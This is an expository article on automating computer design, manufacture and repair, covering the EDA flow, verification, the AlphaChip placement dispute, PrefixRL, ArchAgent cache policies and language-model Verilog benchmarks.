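# How far computers can design, build and repair other computers

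## How a computer is designed, made and repaired

Engineers have used computers to help design other computers since the 1950s. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns a description of a circuit into a layout, the drawing a factory uses to make the chip, and checks the layout for errors. Every large processor now depends on this software, since nobody could place and wire billions of transistors by hand. More recently, AI agents (language models that use tools in a loop, reading each result and trying again) have turned written specifications for small processors into finished layouts. In chip factories, robots move the wafers. Many memory chips can replace a faulty row of cells with a spare.

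Making a computer takes a dozen or so different jobs, and a program may do one of them very well and have no part in the next. People disagree about how much of this work computers can do. A common view is that hardware automation remains confined to narrow tasks, where people have set the goal and an established test can score the result, and that computers do not act on their own in the physical world to build or repair other computers. This view is hard to judge without looking at each job separately.

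### From specification to layout

A processor begins as a specification, a document that sets out what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. Architects then decide which instructions it will run, how many cores it will have, and how much memory will sit beside them. Neither step has a single right answer. Engineers next write the design as register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in Verilog. The code specifies what each register, a small store of bits, holds from one clock cycle to the next.

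The full adder, which adds one column of a binary sum, is small enough to follow from end to end. It takes two bits, a and b, and the carry from the column to its right, and it produces a sum bit and a carry for the column to its left. In Verilog its behaviour fits on one line:

`assign {cout, sum} = a + b + cin;`

The engineer then checks that the line is correct using a testbench, a second program that feeds in values and compares the outputs with the right answers. Three input bits have only eight combinations, so the testbench can try them all. The *Verilog Full Adder Tutorial* (2025) includes a testbench that does this, written for beginners.

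A synthesis tool then turns the code into gates. According to *AutoEDA* (2025), the tool first translates the RTL into an intermediate network, such as one made only of AND gates and inverters. It then reworks that network to shorten its longest paths and maps the result onto standard cells, the small ready-drawn gates that a chip manufacturer supplies. For the adder, the textbook result is five gates. One XOR gate, whose output is 1 when its two inputs differ, compares a with b, and another combines that result with the incoming carry to give the sum. Two AND gates and an OR gate produce the outgoing carry. The list of gates and their connections is called the netlist. Students at SMU, a university in Dallas, run their original testbench again on the synthesised adder because its gates have delays that the line of code did not.

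The next step, place and route, determines where each gate sits on the chip and how the wires run. Cornell University's course notes describe a tool that places the gates in rows and then generates the metal wires between them. *OpenLayout* (2026) divides the work on a full-sized chip into five stages. Floorplanning reserves regions of the chip for functional blocks and for macros, which are large pre-designed pieces such as memories. Power planning lays out the supply grid. Placement gives every cell a legal position, clock tree synthesis builds the network that brings the clock signal to every register at nearly the same moment, and routing draws the remaining wires. A poor floorplan limits what placement can achieve, and a poor placement leaves too little room or time for the clock and the wires, so engineers often have to go back and redo a stage. The lone adder does not need most of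 this work. It has no register and therefore no clock, and its layout is five ready-drawn cells side by side with a few strips of metal above them.

All of these tools need a process design kit (PDK), the rules and component models for one manufacturing process. Researchers without access to a modern factory's kit often use a predictive one, which models a process that no factory runs, so they can measure the resulting layouts but never have them built. The usual measures are power, performance and area (PPA).

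*Insights from Basilisk* (2024) lists the final checks in OpenLane, a free set of tools that turns RTL into the finished file. One program extracts the stray resistance and capacitance of the wires, which slow the signals down. Another looks for violations of the factory's drawing rules, such as two wires too close together. A third compares the drawn layout with the netlist to confirm that they describe the same circuit. The flow ends with a GDSII file, which holds the shapes for every layer of the chip.

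### From layout to working machine

Sending that file to the factory is called tape-out. Mask makers turn each layer into a mask, a plate that blocks light in some places and lets it through in others. The factory coats a silicon wafer with light-sensitive material, projects the mask's pattern onto it, and etches, dopes or deposits material where the pattern allows. Repeating this for every layer takes weeks or months. Machines then test the wafer and saw it into separate chips, and a packaging plant seals each good chip in a case with electrical contacts. Other plants solder the packages to circuit boards and fit the boards into servers along with power supplies, fans and cables. Technicians then install the servers in a data centre.

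A processor design can also run on an FPGA, a chip whose logic an engineer can rewire by loading a new configuration. Design teams often do this before they commit to manufacture. A processor that runs correctly on an FPGA is a working design, but nobody has yet made it as its own chip.

Parts wear out or fail in service, and "repair" can mean three different responses. In fault masking, several copies of a circuit do the same work, and the majority result overrides a faulty one. In reconfiguration, the system switches to a spare that is already present. Replacement means fitting a new part, and is the only one of the three that needs a person or a robot arm.

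### Why verification takes so long

Before a chip is manufactured, verification uses simulation or proof to check that its design meets the specification. An error missed at this stage can require a new set of masks and another manufacturing run. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people working on chip and FPGA projects, found that verification takes roughly half of project time. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI agents for chip design, mentions in passing a figure of over 60% of the design cycle. Neither source measures cost, though the common claim that verification dominates the cost of a chip is plausible for the design stage, where engineers' time is a large expense.

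Most chips need at least one correction. Harry Foster, chief scientist for verification at Siemens, reports in Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that only 5% of respondents on custom-chip projects had a first manufactured version that was fit for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives about 30% and then 24% for earlier rounds, but the survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the long decline is less certain than the recent one. The 2026 sample had 320 people on such projects, so 5% is 16 people. Foster says the data would not support blaming a single cause.

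A circuit can have too many possible inputs to test them all. A full adder has only eight input combinations, but a multiplier with two 32-bit inputs has 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19. A machine that tried a billion a second would need about 585 years to finish. Laying out such a multiplier, by contrast, is a student exercise in Universiti Teknologi Malaysia's *VLSI Physical Design Lab Tutorial* (2026), which uses OpenLane.

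Memory greatly increases the number of cases to check. *Design Automation in IBM*, a 1981 history by Case, Correia and colleagues, gives the formula for manufacturing-fault tests, where the counting is the same. A circuit with *n* inputs and *m* independent storage elements has at least 2^(*n*+*m*) combinations of input and state. Adding one 32-bit register therefore multiplies the count by more than four billion, and a processor has millions of storage bits. IBM once tested its circuit cards exhaustively but stopped when cards grew beyond ten or twenty circuits.

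In simulation, engineers test only a sample of a design's possible behaviour. They list the situations they care about and measure how many the tests have reached, but a design can pass every test and still be wrong. Abraham (2015) points out in *Design Verification* that a bug may occur only on one particular transition from one particular state, and a simulation is not guaranteed to take that transition. Running the design on FPGAs is much faster than simulation, fast enough to start an operating system, but it still tests only a sample.

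Formal proof covers every input at once by reasoning about the circuit's structure, so checking a multiplier need not take 585 years. Engineers used proof to find a bug in the floating-point adder of a Centaur processor that occurred for exactly one pair of numbers, which simulation would almost certainly have missed. The standard automatic methods that work well on adders failed on multipliers, but newer algebraic techniques can verify some large multipliers in seconds or minutes. Formal proof is limited by scale. Abraham (2020), in *Design Verification*, describes formal verification as exhaustive for small modules, but a whole processor is a large design. A proof also shows only that the circuit matches the properties somebody wrote down, so it can succeed even if those properties misstate what the users wanted.

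### What computers took over, and when

The earliest programs left the creative part of design to people. In *A Progress Report on Computer Applications in Computer Design* (around 1954), Cray and Kisch, two engineers at Remington Rand Univac, described how they used one computer to help build the next. People wrote the new machine's logic as several hundred to several thousand equations. This took weeks or months, and the engineers made no serious attempt to mechanise it. A Univac 1103 then checked the equations against the rules of the hardware, such as the limit of four "or" inputs per switch, in hours instead of the weeks people took. It also simulated the new machine. The designer typed a pattern of 1s to stand for the buttons pressed on an imaginary control panel, and the computer printed the panel's lights as 1s and 0s. Finally, it assigned the components to their racks and printed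 wiring lists, with the length and colour of each wire, for people to follow.

IBM turned to automated design out of concern about a shortage of engineers. In *Stretch Automation of Design*, an internal memo on the company's planned Stretch computer, Snyder (1956) argued that the number of experienced people was limited and that the old methods would put the schedule in doubt. Two years later, in *The Recording, Checking, and Printing of Logic Diagrams*, Kloomok, Case and Graff (1958) observed that routine work was growing faster than creative engineering, and listed assigning parts to cards and routing wires among the routine tasks. IBM soon had panel-wiring programs that chose which physical wires would make the connections in a logic diagram. Engineers could overrule the programs on any wire, a policy that Case and colleagues call a workable compromise. By the mid-1960s IBM also had programs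 that generated tests to locate faults in its System/360 computers, which was an early step in automating repair but covered only diagnosis.

At Bell Labs, a computer helped with the physical work of building computers as well as their design. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, Pat Pistilli developed BLADES, a system that planned the placement of standard transistor modules on large boards and routed the wires between them. He then built a controller through which the same computer drove an automatic machine that cut, stripped and wrapped the wires. EEJournal's *A Brief and Personal History of EDA, Part 1* reports that the time for design, layout and debugging fell from six months to one month per board, and fabrication time from a month to a day or two. These figures come from a retrospective article, and the machine did only the wiring.

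One or two engineers with slide rules could design an early integrated circuit, according to the Computer History Museum, and a layout specialist drew its masks on plastic sheets. By 1966 James Koford and colleagues at IBM were converting circuit designs into mask patterns automatically, according to the Computer History Museum's *1966*, and Koford later worked on place-and-route software at Fairchild. But in the 1970s operators still copied hand-drawn layouts into computers. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *CAD tools appear* traces the GDSII format to a system from that period.

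Carver Mead and Lynn Conway's textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, published around 1980, reduced the factory's drawing rules to a short set that anyone could learn, so people who understood computers but not semiconductor physics could design chips. In the 1980s, commercial logic synthesis tools let engineers write the behaviour in code and have the tool find the gates, as in the adder above, instead of working them out themselves. AI agents now write the code and operate the tools, although, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, human engineers still define the architecture.

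### Three questions, and the evidence for answering them

Three questions apply to any system in this history or since: who sets the goal, who or what checks the result, and who or what does the physical work. The answers can vary independently. With BLADES, people set the goal, a program checked the wiring rules while engineers did the debugging, and a machine wrapped the wires. An AI agent may write the design for a whole processor and check it by simulation, yet do none of the physical work of making it.

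Existing scales of autonomy tend to merge the questions or leave one out. Zang and colleagues grade design systems from L0, drawing by hand, to L4. At L1, people define the flow and tools solve the sub-problems. At L3, an AI system drives the tasks and a person monitors it. At L4, which they place in the future, the system goes from RTL code to a GDSII layout file without human intervention, though a person still defines the intent. The scale does not cover manufacturing.

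There are several kinds of evidence on these questions, and each can settle only some of them. A controlled comparison, in which people and a program lay out the same circuit under the same conditions, can show which does better on that circuit, but not who could have thought of it. Benchmarks measure how many set problems a model solves, and these are usually smaller and tidier than real ones. A case report of one finished processor proves that the task is possible, but not how often attempts fail. Company records cover chips in actual use, but companies choose what to publish. Surveys record what engineers report about their projects, which is weak evidence about causes.

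Laboratory experiments on repair test whether a mechanism copes with the faults that the experimenters chose to inject. Field data show which faults occur in practice. Observing a factory can establish who or what handles the parts there. Theory can show that a machine able to build machines is logically possible, and what it would need. A useful measure is manufacturing closure, the share of its own parts, materials and operations that a machine can supply itself. Even with a proof that full closure is possible in principle, an engineer would still have to work out how to reach it with real materials.

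## Controlled comparisons of automated and human circuit design

Macro placement is well suited to comparing people with programs because researchers can hold nearly everything else fixed. A large chip has dozens of blocks, and one block can contain a few hundred macros, mostly memories, among millions of standard cells. The same commercial tool can finish the layout whether a person or a program places the macros.

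### The placement problem

A placement program takes a netlist and an empty rectangle and must position every macro without overlaps. A good arrangement keeps the wires short, leaves room to route them, and lets every signal arrive on time. An engineer has to finish the layout to know for certain how good an arrangement is. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google, reports that this takes up to 72 hours per attempt, so a program that tries thousands of arrangements needs a quicker estimate.

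The usual estimate is half-perimeter wirelength. For each net, meaning a set of pins that one wire must join, the program draws the smallest box around the pins and adds its width to its height:

HPWL = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

A net with pins at (0,0), (4,1) and (2,5) scores 4 + 5 = 9. A real wire can be that short if it branches at (2,1). With four or more pins, the shortest wire may be longer than the half-perimeter, but never shorter. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020), an earlier preprint on the same work, adds 1 in each direction, which gives 11. The addition is the same for every placement of the net, so it does not affect which placement scores best. The preprint also multiplies each net's score by a factor that rises with the number of pins, to correct for the underestimate.

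Placement is NP-hard, so no known algorithm always finds the best arrangement in a time that grows only as a power of the number of macros, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Mirhoseini and colleagues calculate that 1,000 clusters of components on a grid of 1,000 cells have about 1,000! arrangements, which is more than 10^2500. The problem is hard because moving one macro changes the best positions for the others. The number of arrangements alone would not make it hard, since 1,000 names also have 1,000! possible orders and a computer can sort them almost instantly.

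Simulated annealing, a standard method since the 1980s, searches by trial and error. The program starts from an arrangement and makes a small random change, such as swapping two macros. If the cost falls, it keeps the change. If the cost rises by Δ, it still keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is called the temperature. The program lowers T as the search goes on. Accepting some bad moves early lets it escape arrangements that no single change would improve.

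In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), for example, the search starts at a temperature of T = 0.005 and ends at 0.00000001. A change that raises the cost by 0.005 has a 37% chance of acceptance at the start and practically none at the end. The group, at the University of California, San Diego, first posted the paper in 2023, and a journal accepted a much revised version in December 2025.

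### How AlphaChip places a block

Google's placer, later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning. A neural network tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. AlphaChip is supposed to carry over what it learned from earlier blocks, whereas annealing starts afresh on each one.

First, to simplify the block, a partitioning program groups its millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters. The empty rectangle becomes a grid with at most 128 rows and 128 columns.

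A graph neural network then encodes the netlist as lists of numbers. Each macro and cluster starts with its type, width, height, position and connections. In each round, the network updates the values for every connection using the two components it joins, then updates the values for every component using the average of its connections. After several rounds, a macro's values also reflect components it connects to only through others. To train this encoder, the researchers generated 2,000 placements for each of five blocks and had the network predict each placement's score.

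AlphaChip places macros one at a time, largest first. For each macro, it produces a probability for every grid cell. A mask rules out the cells where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense. After AlphaChip has placed all the macros, a simpler method places the clusters of standard cells, modelling the connections between them as springs.

Only then does AlphaChip receive a reward. In the 2021 paper, Mirhoseini and colleagues define it as:

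R = −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

Congestion measures how much of the available wiring space the nets would use, averaged over the most crowded tenth of the grid. The reward is zero until the layout is complete, so the network gets only one number to learn from for each layout of several hundred macros.

For the main comparison, the researchers pre-trained the network for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). They then trained it further on each new block for up to six hours, using 16 graphics processors. Without further training, a pre-trained network could place a new block in under a second, though less well. On the blocks they tested, a pre-trained network scored better after 12 hours of further training than a network trained from scratch for 24 hours.

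### The 2021 comparison with human layouts

The researchers compared AlphaChip with a production design team on five TPU blocks that were not in the training set. According to the preprint, the team had refined its layouts over several weeks, with feedback from a commercial tool. The table gives the human result first and AlphaChip's second, and lower is better throughout. Worst lateness is how far the slowest signal misses its deadline, and total lateness is the sum of all the misses.

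| Block | Worst lateness (ps) | Total lateness (ns) | Area (mm²) | Power (W) | Wirelength (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 / 84 | 47.6 / 23.3 | 1.681 / 1.682 | 3.74 / 3.59 | 51.12 / 51.29 |
| 2 | 75 / 59 | 98.1 / 170.0 | 0.830 / 0.695 | 3.56 / 3.13 | 62.92 / 59.11 |
| 3 | 18 / 11 | 0.2 / 2.2 | 0.870 / 0.868 | 1.42 / 1.38 | 20.74 / 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 / 52 | 17.9 / 0.7 | 0.948 / 0.943 | 2.17 / 2.21 | 29.16 / 28.50 |
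| 5 | 107 / 68 | 97.2 / 141.0 | 1.481 / 1.472 | 3.23 / 3.28 | 37.99 / 36.59 |

The paper's abstract describes the layouts as "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". AlphaChip had the smaller worst lateness on all five blocks, and on block 2 it used 16% less area and 12% less power. But its total lateness was larger on three of the five, including block 2, where it was 73% larger. The results support a claim that AlphaChip roughly matched the design team in much less time, though five blocks is a small sample.

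AlphaChip did better than the two other automated methods tested. RePlAce, an academic program that spreads components apart as if they were electric charges, produced unusable layouts for three of the five blocks. In the preprint, Mirhoseini and colleagues ran simulated annealing 128 times per block with different settings and kept the best result. These layouts still averaged 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's. Other researchers doubted that the comparisons were fair, and outsiders could not repeat the test because the TPU blocks are confidential.

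### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google released code for the method in January 2022, but supplied only compiled versions of two parts, the one that calculates the score and the one that places the standard cells. An unpublished study by another group at Google had already argued that a better version of simulated annealing would beat AlphaChip. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a reply to critics by three of AlphaChip's creators, reports that a Google committee declined to publish that study in 2022 because the experiments did not support its claims.

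Cheng and colleagues presented the first large outside test of AlphaChip at a conference in 2023. They used three open-source processor designs, Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool, in 45 nm and 12 nm technologies. They compared AlphaChip with methods including annealing, RePlAce, human layouts, and a macro placer sold by the design-software company Cadence. They trained AlphaChip from scratch on eight graphics processors, with 26 parallel processes generating practice placements. The annealing program ran 320 parallel searches for 12.5 hours. They concluded that both annealing and people did better than AlphaChip.

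*Nature* attached an editor's note to the 2021 paper in September 2023 and began a second review. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum that clarified the methods. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor who found "little that actually needs correcting". Google also released the weights of a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, which let outsiders test AlphaChip with pre-training for the first time.

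Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, renewed the criticism in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024. He compared the *Nature* paper with the conference paper and the unpublished Google study, and alleged irreproducible methods, selective reporting and probable leakage of test data into training. Goldie and colleagues answer that he offered no evidence of misconduct, that he had co-written the unpublished study without saying so, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. They too have an interest in the dispute. They also say Markov ran no new experiments. If so, his case on performance depends on whether the earlier tests were sound.

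Google's researchers objected mainly to the lack of pre-training in the 2023 test, which they compared to judging a Go program that had never seen a game. On Ariane, a network trained from scratch had taken 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained one reached in six. The 2021 work had also used 512 processes to generate practice placements instead of 26, and 16 graphics processors instead of eight. On all four test circuits with available training curves, training stopped before it had settled. The researchers also objected to the use of 45 nm and 12 nm circuits, because Google's own were below 7 nm, where crowded wiring causes trouble at lower densities.

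Cheng and colleagues defended leaving out pre-training by saying that Google's code came without scripts for it and that, according to Google's own instructions, training from scratch on Ariane matched or beat the published result. Goldie and colleagues replied that pre-training only means running the program on several examples, which the code had always allowed.

The reply also describes a blind trial that Google ran in May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked unlabelled layouts by their final measurements, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. Against a second commercial placer, it won on 15, lost on one and tied on four. AlphaChip most often produced the best layout, followed by the human experts. Blinding makes this better evidence than an ordinary company claim.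 But the reply gives no tally against the human experts, licence terms prevented it from naming the commercial tools, and nobody outside Google can check the layouts.

### The repeated test of 2025

For the journal version, Cheng and colleagues reran the comparison with most of the objections in mind. They used Google's pre-trained network and pre-trained their own, raised the number of practice processes to 256, doubled the length of training, and repeated runs that failed. They kept eight graphics processors, citing a later Google paper that recommended that arrangement. They added a predictive 7 nm kit, giving nine combinations of design and technology, and separately tested the one 7 nm circuit Google had made public, a version of Ariane. On that circuit their AlphaChip runs scored 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's published run, which is good evidence that the team was operating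 AlphaChip correctly.

They also improved the annealing program. It now ran 80 searches at once and periodically copied the eight best arrangements over the others. The new version used a quarter as many processors as the 2023 version.

Annealing produced shorter wires than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases and a better score in six. AlphaChip did better on timing. The paper reports six cases in which AlphaChip's total lateness was smaller, but its results table supports at most five. The measures can disagree widely, as they did for BlackParrot at 45 nm.

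| Method | AlphaChip's score (lower is better) | Wirelength (m) | Power (W) | Total lateness (ns) | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4.57 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4.51 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4.49 | 868 | 0.31 |
| Cadence's placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4.43 | 356 | 2.64 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4.47 | 322 | none |

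At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36. The CPU-hours count each graphics processor as ten CPUs and exclude pre-training.

Timing results vary considerably from run to run. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7 nm Ariane, the total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 ns, compared with 37 to 141 ns across ten annealing runs. Of two AlphaChip runs with identical settings on the same machine, one could succeed while the other failed to learn at all. A lead of a few tens of nanoseconds in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one method is better. The difference in the computing resources used is far too large for this variation to explain.

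On the two larger designs, BlackParrot and MemPool, the paper rates the human layouts better than AlphaChip's in five of six cases. Cadence's commercial placer did better against people. In the published figures, its wires were shorter than the human ones in all nine cases, and it never took more than two hours, but the human layouts had less total lateness in seven of the nine.

These human layouts are not equivalent to Google's. Individuals at IBM, ETH Zurich and the authors' own university made them, spending less than 12 hours on each. A production team with several weeks might have done better. The 2021 and 2025 comparisons used different standards of human skill, and neither shows how much the individual designer mattered.

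### What is settled, and what is not

The repeated test answered several of the objections. Neither more computing and pre-training nor a move to 7 nm put AlphaChip ahead of annealing overall on the public circuits. Goldie and colleagues had also called it unfair to use commercial software released years after their method, but the 2019, 2020 and 2021 versions of Cadence's placer gave similar results on Ariane.

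Google's side was right that pre-training can matter a great deal on a large circuit. Cheng and colleagues joined four copies of the 7 nm Ariane to make a circuit with 532 macros, and AlphaChip failed when trained from scratch but succeeded with pre-training. But the successful run took 189 hours, and annealing found a better placement in ten. On the ordinary Ariane, pre-training saved little time, contrary to Google's earlier findings.

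The accusation that AlphaChip owed part of its success to hidden help from a commercial tool has also weakened. Before AlphaChip starts, the tool gives the standard cells rough positions, which guide their grouping into clusters. The 2023 paper found that this information could improve wirelength by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues removed the information on a TPU block and saw no loss of quality. The 2025 test, with newer code, also found little difference.

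How well AlphaChip does on Google's own blocks remains open. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPU, and a separate team inside the company reproduced the *Nature* results before the code was released. Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025. Both sides' results could be correct, since a network trained on 20 TPU blocks may well do better on another TPU block than on a different type of processor. To test this, Google or another company would have to release a modern block publicly. Until then, the evidence does not support a general claim that AlphaChip is better than human designers or older programs.

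Researchers have built many other learned placers. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) describes several, including ChiPFormer, which learns from a stored collection of placements, and MaskRegulate, which improves an existing layout instead of starting from an empty one. Cheng and colleagues complain that most of the learned placers since 2021 have been tested only on old contest circuits, without measurements from a finished layout. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026), whose title implies that this level has not yet been reached, criticises AlphaChip for needing too many practice placements and favours learning the reward from the work of human experts.

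### Whether a good score means a good chip

AlphaChip and annealing both optimize an estimated score, so their usefulness depends on how well that score predicts the final power, performance and area. The BlackParrot table suggests that it predicts timing poorly, since annealing had the best score of the five layouts but the worst timing, and the human layout had the worst score but the best timing.

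Cheng and colleagues examined this more systematically with 30 AlphaChip placements of the 7 nm Ariane. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the placements identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The score's correlation was 0.40 with final wirelength, 0.32 with power, 0.09 with total lateness and 0.06 with area. If two of these placements were picked at random, the one with the better score would have shorter wires about 70% of the time and smaller total lateness about 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

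The sample makes the score look somewhat less useful than it is. It included only placements that already scored below 1.0, and a measure that separates bad layouts from good ones may still fail to rank the good ones. Goldie and colleagues raised this objection to a similar analysis in the 2023 paper, which also relied on a single circuit. They point out that similar estimates used in AutoDMP, another placement program, did correlate with the final results. They add that machine learning often succeeds with imperfect targets, as when language models learn by guessing the next word. That is a fair defence of using such a score in training, but not of choosing between two good placements by score alone. Annealing's six wins on score in the 2025 test should therefore count for less than measurements from the finished layouts.

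### Adders from reinforcement learning

A program can avoid relying on a weak estimate if the real measurement is quick enough to use as the reward. Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022) did this for adders in the Nvidia paper *PrefixRL*.

The simplest way to add two 32-bit numbers is to connect 32 full adders in a row, but the last one may have to wait for a carry to pass through all the others. A parallel prefix adder reduces this delay. For each column, it works out whether the two bits create a carry on their own and whether they would pass on an incoming one. It then combines these results for neighbouring columns. With four columns, the circuit can combine the first pair and the second pair at the same time and then merge the two results, which takes two steps instead of three. With 32 columns, five steps are enough. The columns can be grouped in many ways, and faster arrangements usually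 need more gates or wiring.

In PrefixRL, a neural network builds a prefix circuit on a grid whose rules allow only legal designs. A synthesis tool then calculates the circuit's area and delay, which determine the network's reward. The network began with no examples of existing designs. At the same delay, its best 32-bit adders took up to 16.0% less area than existing designs, and its best 64-bit adders took up to 30.2% less. Some were also smaller and faster than the adders a commercial tool produced with an industrial cell library, even though the network had trained with open-source tools and cells.

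"Up to" refers to the largest savings, so the typical gain was smaller. An adder also suits a learning program very well, and a whole processor has none of the same advantages. An adder is small and exactly defined, and the rules exclude illegal designs, so the network cannot earn a reward for one that gives wrong sums.

### Cache policies from a language model

Placement programs and PrefixRL work on circuits whose behaviour people have already specified. *ArchAgent* (2026) describes a system that works on an earlier stage, the architecture, by inventing replacement policies for a processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of data the processor is likely to need again. A replacement policy decides what to discard when the cache is full. If it discards data that the program needs a moment later, the processor has to wait for slower memory. Computer architects have worked on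 these policies for many years and enter them in competitions, so there were good human designs to compare with ArchAgent's.

ArchAgent runs on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs through repeated rounds of change and selection. A later paper, *ArchAgent v2* (2026), explains the process. A language model receives a prompt to act as an expert computer architect, with a description of how the simulator, ChampSim, represents a cache and a limit of 48 kilobytes for the policy's own records. The model writes a policy in C++. ChampSim then runs the policy on traces (recordings of what real programs did) and measures how many instructions the processor completes per clock cycle. The better policies become the starting point for the next round.

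On public traces from Google's multi-core workloads, ArchAgent found a policy in two days that beat the previous best by 5.3%. On SPEC 2006, an older set of single-core test programs, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%. People had already tuned their policies heavily for the SPEC programs, which probably left less room for improvement. The paper estimates that ArchAgent reached these gains three to five times faster than people had developed the earlier policies. That estimate is much less certain than the simulated speeds, because it compares a program's running time with human projects that were not carried out under the same conditions.

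The speeds depend on the simulator. A search that tries many policies may find one that exploits a simplification in ChampSim and would do less well on a real chip, and *ArchAgent* calls for more accurate and faster simulators. People chose the traces, the storage limit and the measure of success, but within those limits the system produced new designs that beat the best published human ones, rather than only arranging parts designed by others.

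The paper also suggests that if a chip shipped with an adjustable cache policy, its owner could use ArchAgent to tune the policy for the programs that machine runs, which would be impractical by hand. In simulation, this tuning gained 2.4% over the previous best on the single-core SPEC programs, more than twice the gain from the general policy. *ArchAgent v2* covers prefetching, in which the processor predicts what data a program will need and fetches it in advance. It again compares the results with human designs from a competition.

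## Benchmark tests of language models on chip-design tasks

AlphaChip and PrefixRL each solve one kind of problem, but a language model can attempt any task an engineer can describe in words. Researchers therefore test language models on benchmarks, which now cover most stages of chip design, from writing a few lines of Verilog to running a commercial place-and-route tool.

### How a test works

The model usually receives a written description of a circuit, with the names and widths of its inputs and outputs, and replies with RTL code. For a full adder, the description might be "add the bits a, b and cin, and output the sum and the carry". A simulator then runs the code with a testbench that the model has not seen. The code passes only if every output is right, so an adder with one wrong carry fails, just like code that does not compile.

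Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore collect several answers to each problem and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers passes. If c of a model's n answers pass, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n all fail. With 3 correct answers in 10, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. Of the 252 ways to pick five of the ten answers, 21 include no correct one, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark score is the average over all the problems.

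A pass@5 of 92% is useful only if someone can tell which of the five answers is correct. *Kolpona* (2026) describes a system that has several agents attempt each problem and then submits one answer. On 78 problems, at least one agent found a correct answer for 71.8%, but the submitted answer was correct for only 59.0%.

### The first benchmarks

VerilogEval (2023) and RTLLM became the standard tests. Their second versions have 156 and 50 problems respectively, all on small circuits. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 16 lines of code per problem in VerilogEval and 46 in RTLLM. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 63% of VerilogEval's problems at the first attempt.

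Newer models approach the maximum score on these tests. *VeriTrace* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 81.4% of VerilogEval on its own and 100% as part of an agent system. In *BEHAVE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra scored between 95.7% and 99.4% on three existing benchmarks, and 85.0% on a new one by the same researchers.

Some of the remaining failures are caused by errors in the benchmark. *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) sets aside seven VerilogEval problems as faulty, and the VeriTrace researchers had to correct one whose testbench did not match its description. A gap of two or three points between strong models on VerilogEval is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

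### Harder tests of writing and debugging code

Pinckney and colleagues at Nvidia built a harder benchmark called CVDP. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems from scratch, and the team kept 783 after quality checks. The problems fall into 13 categories, including changing existing code, fixing bugs and writing testbenches. In June 2025 the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34% of the code-generation problems at the first attempt. It solved 53% of the debugging problems, 48% of those that required new RTL from a description, and only 6% of those that required a checker, the part of a testbench that decides whether an output is right.

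In *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026) repeated the test with models from early 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 58.6%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 50.7%. The rise from 34% probably overstates the progress, because the new test probably left out the testbench and assertion categories, where models do worst. The new percentages all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 302, while CVDP has 494 code-generation problems of this type, 305 of which need no commercial simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 2025 results on the other categories average about 43%, which would make the improvement about 15 points rather than 25.

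Yubeaton and colleagues also tested whether models do better with access to a compiler and a simulator. On a separate set of problems, the tools raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 36.7% to 43.5% but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 47.4% to 42.4%. Gemini scored 47.6% with the tools when its instructions required it to read every file, write a plan and check its work. With the original instructions, it ran a simulation in 27% of its successful attempts and 8% of its failed ones. This doesn't prove that simulating helped, since easier problems may also be easier to simulate.

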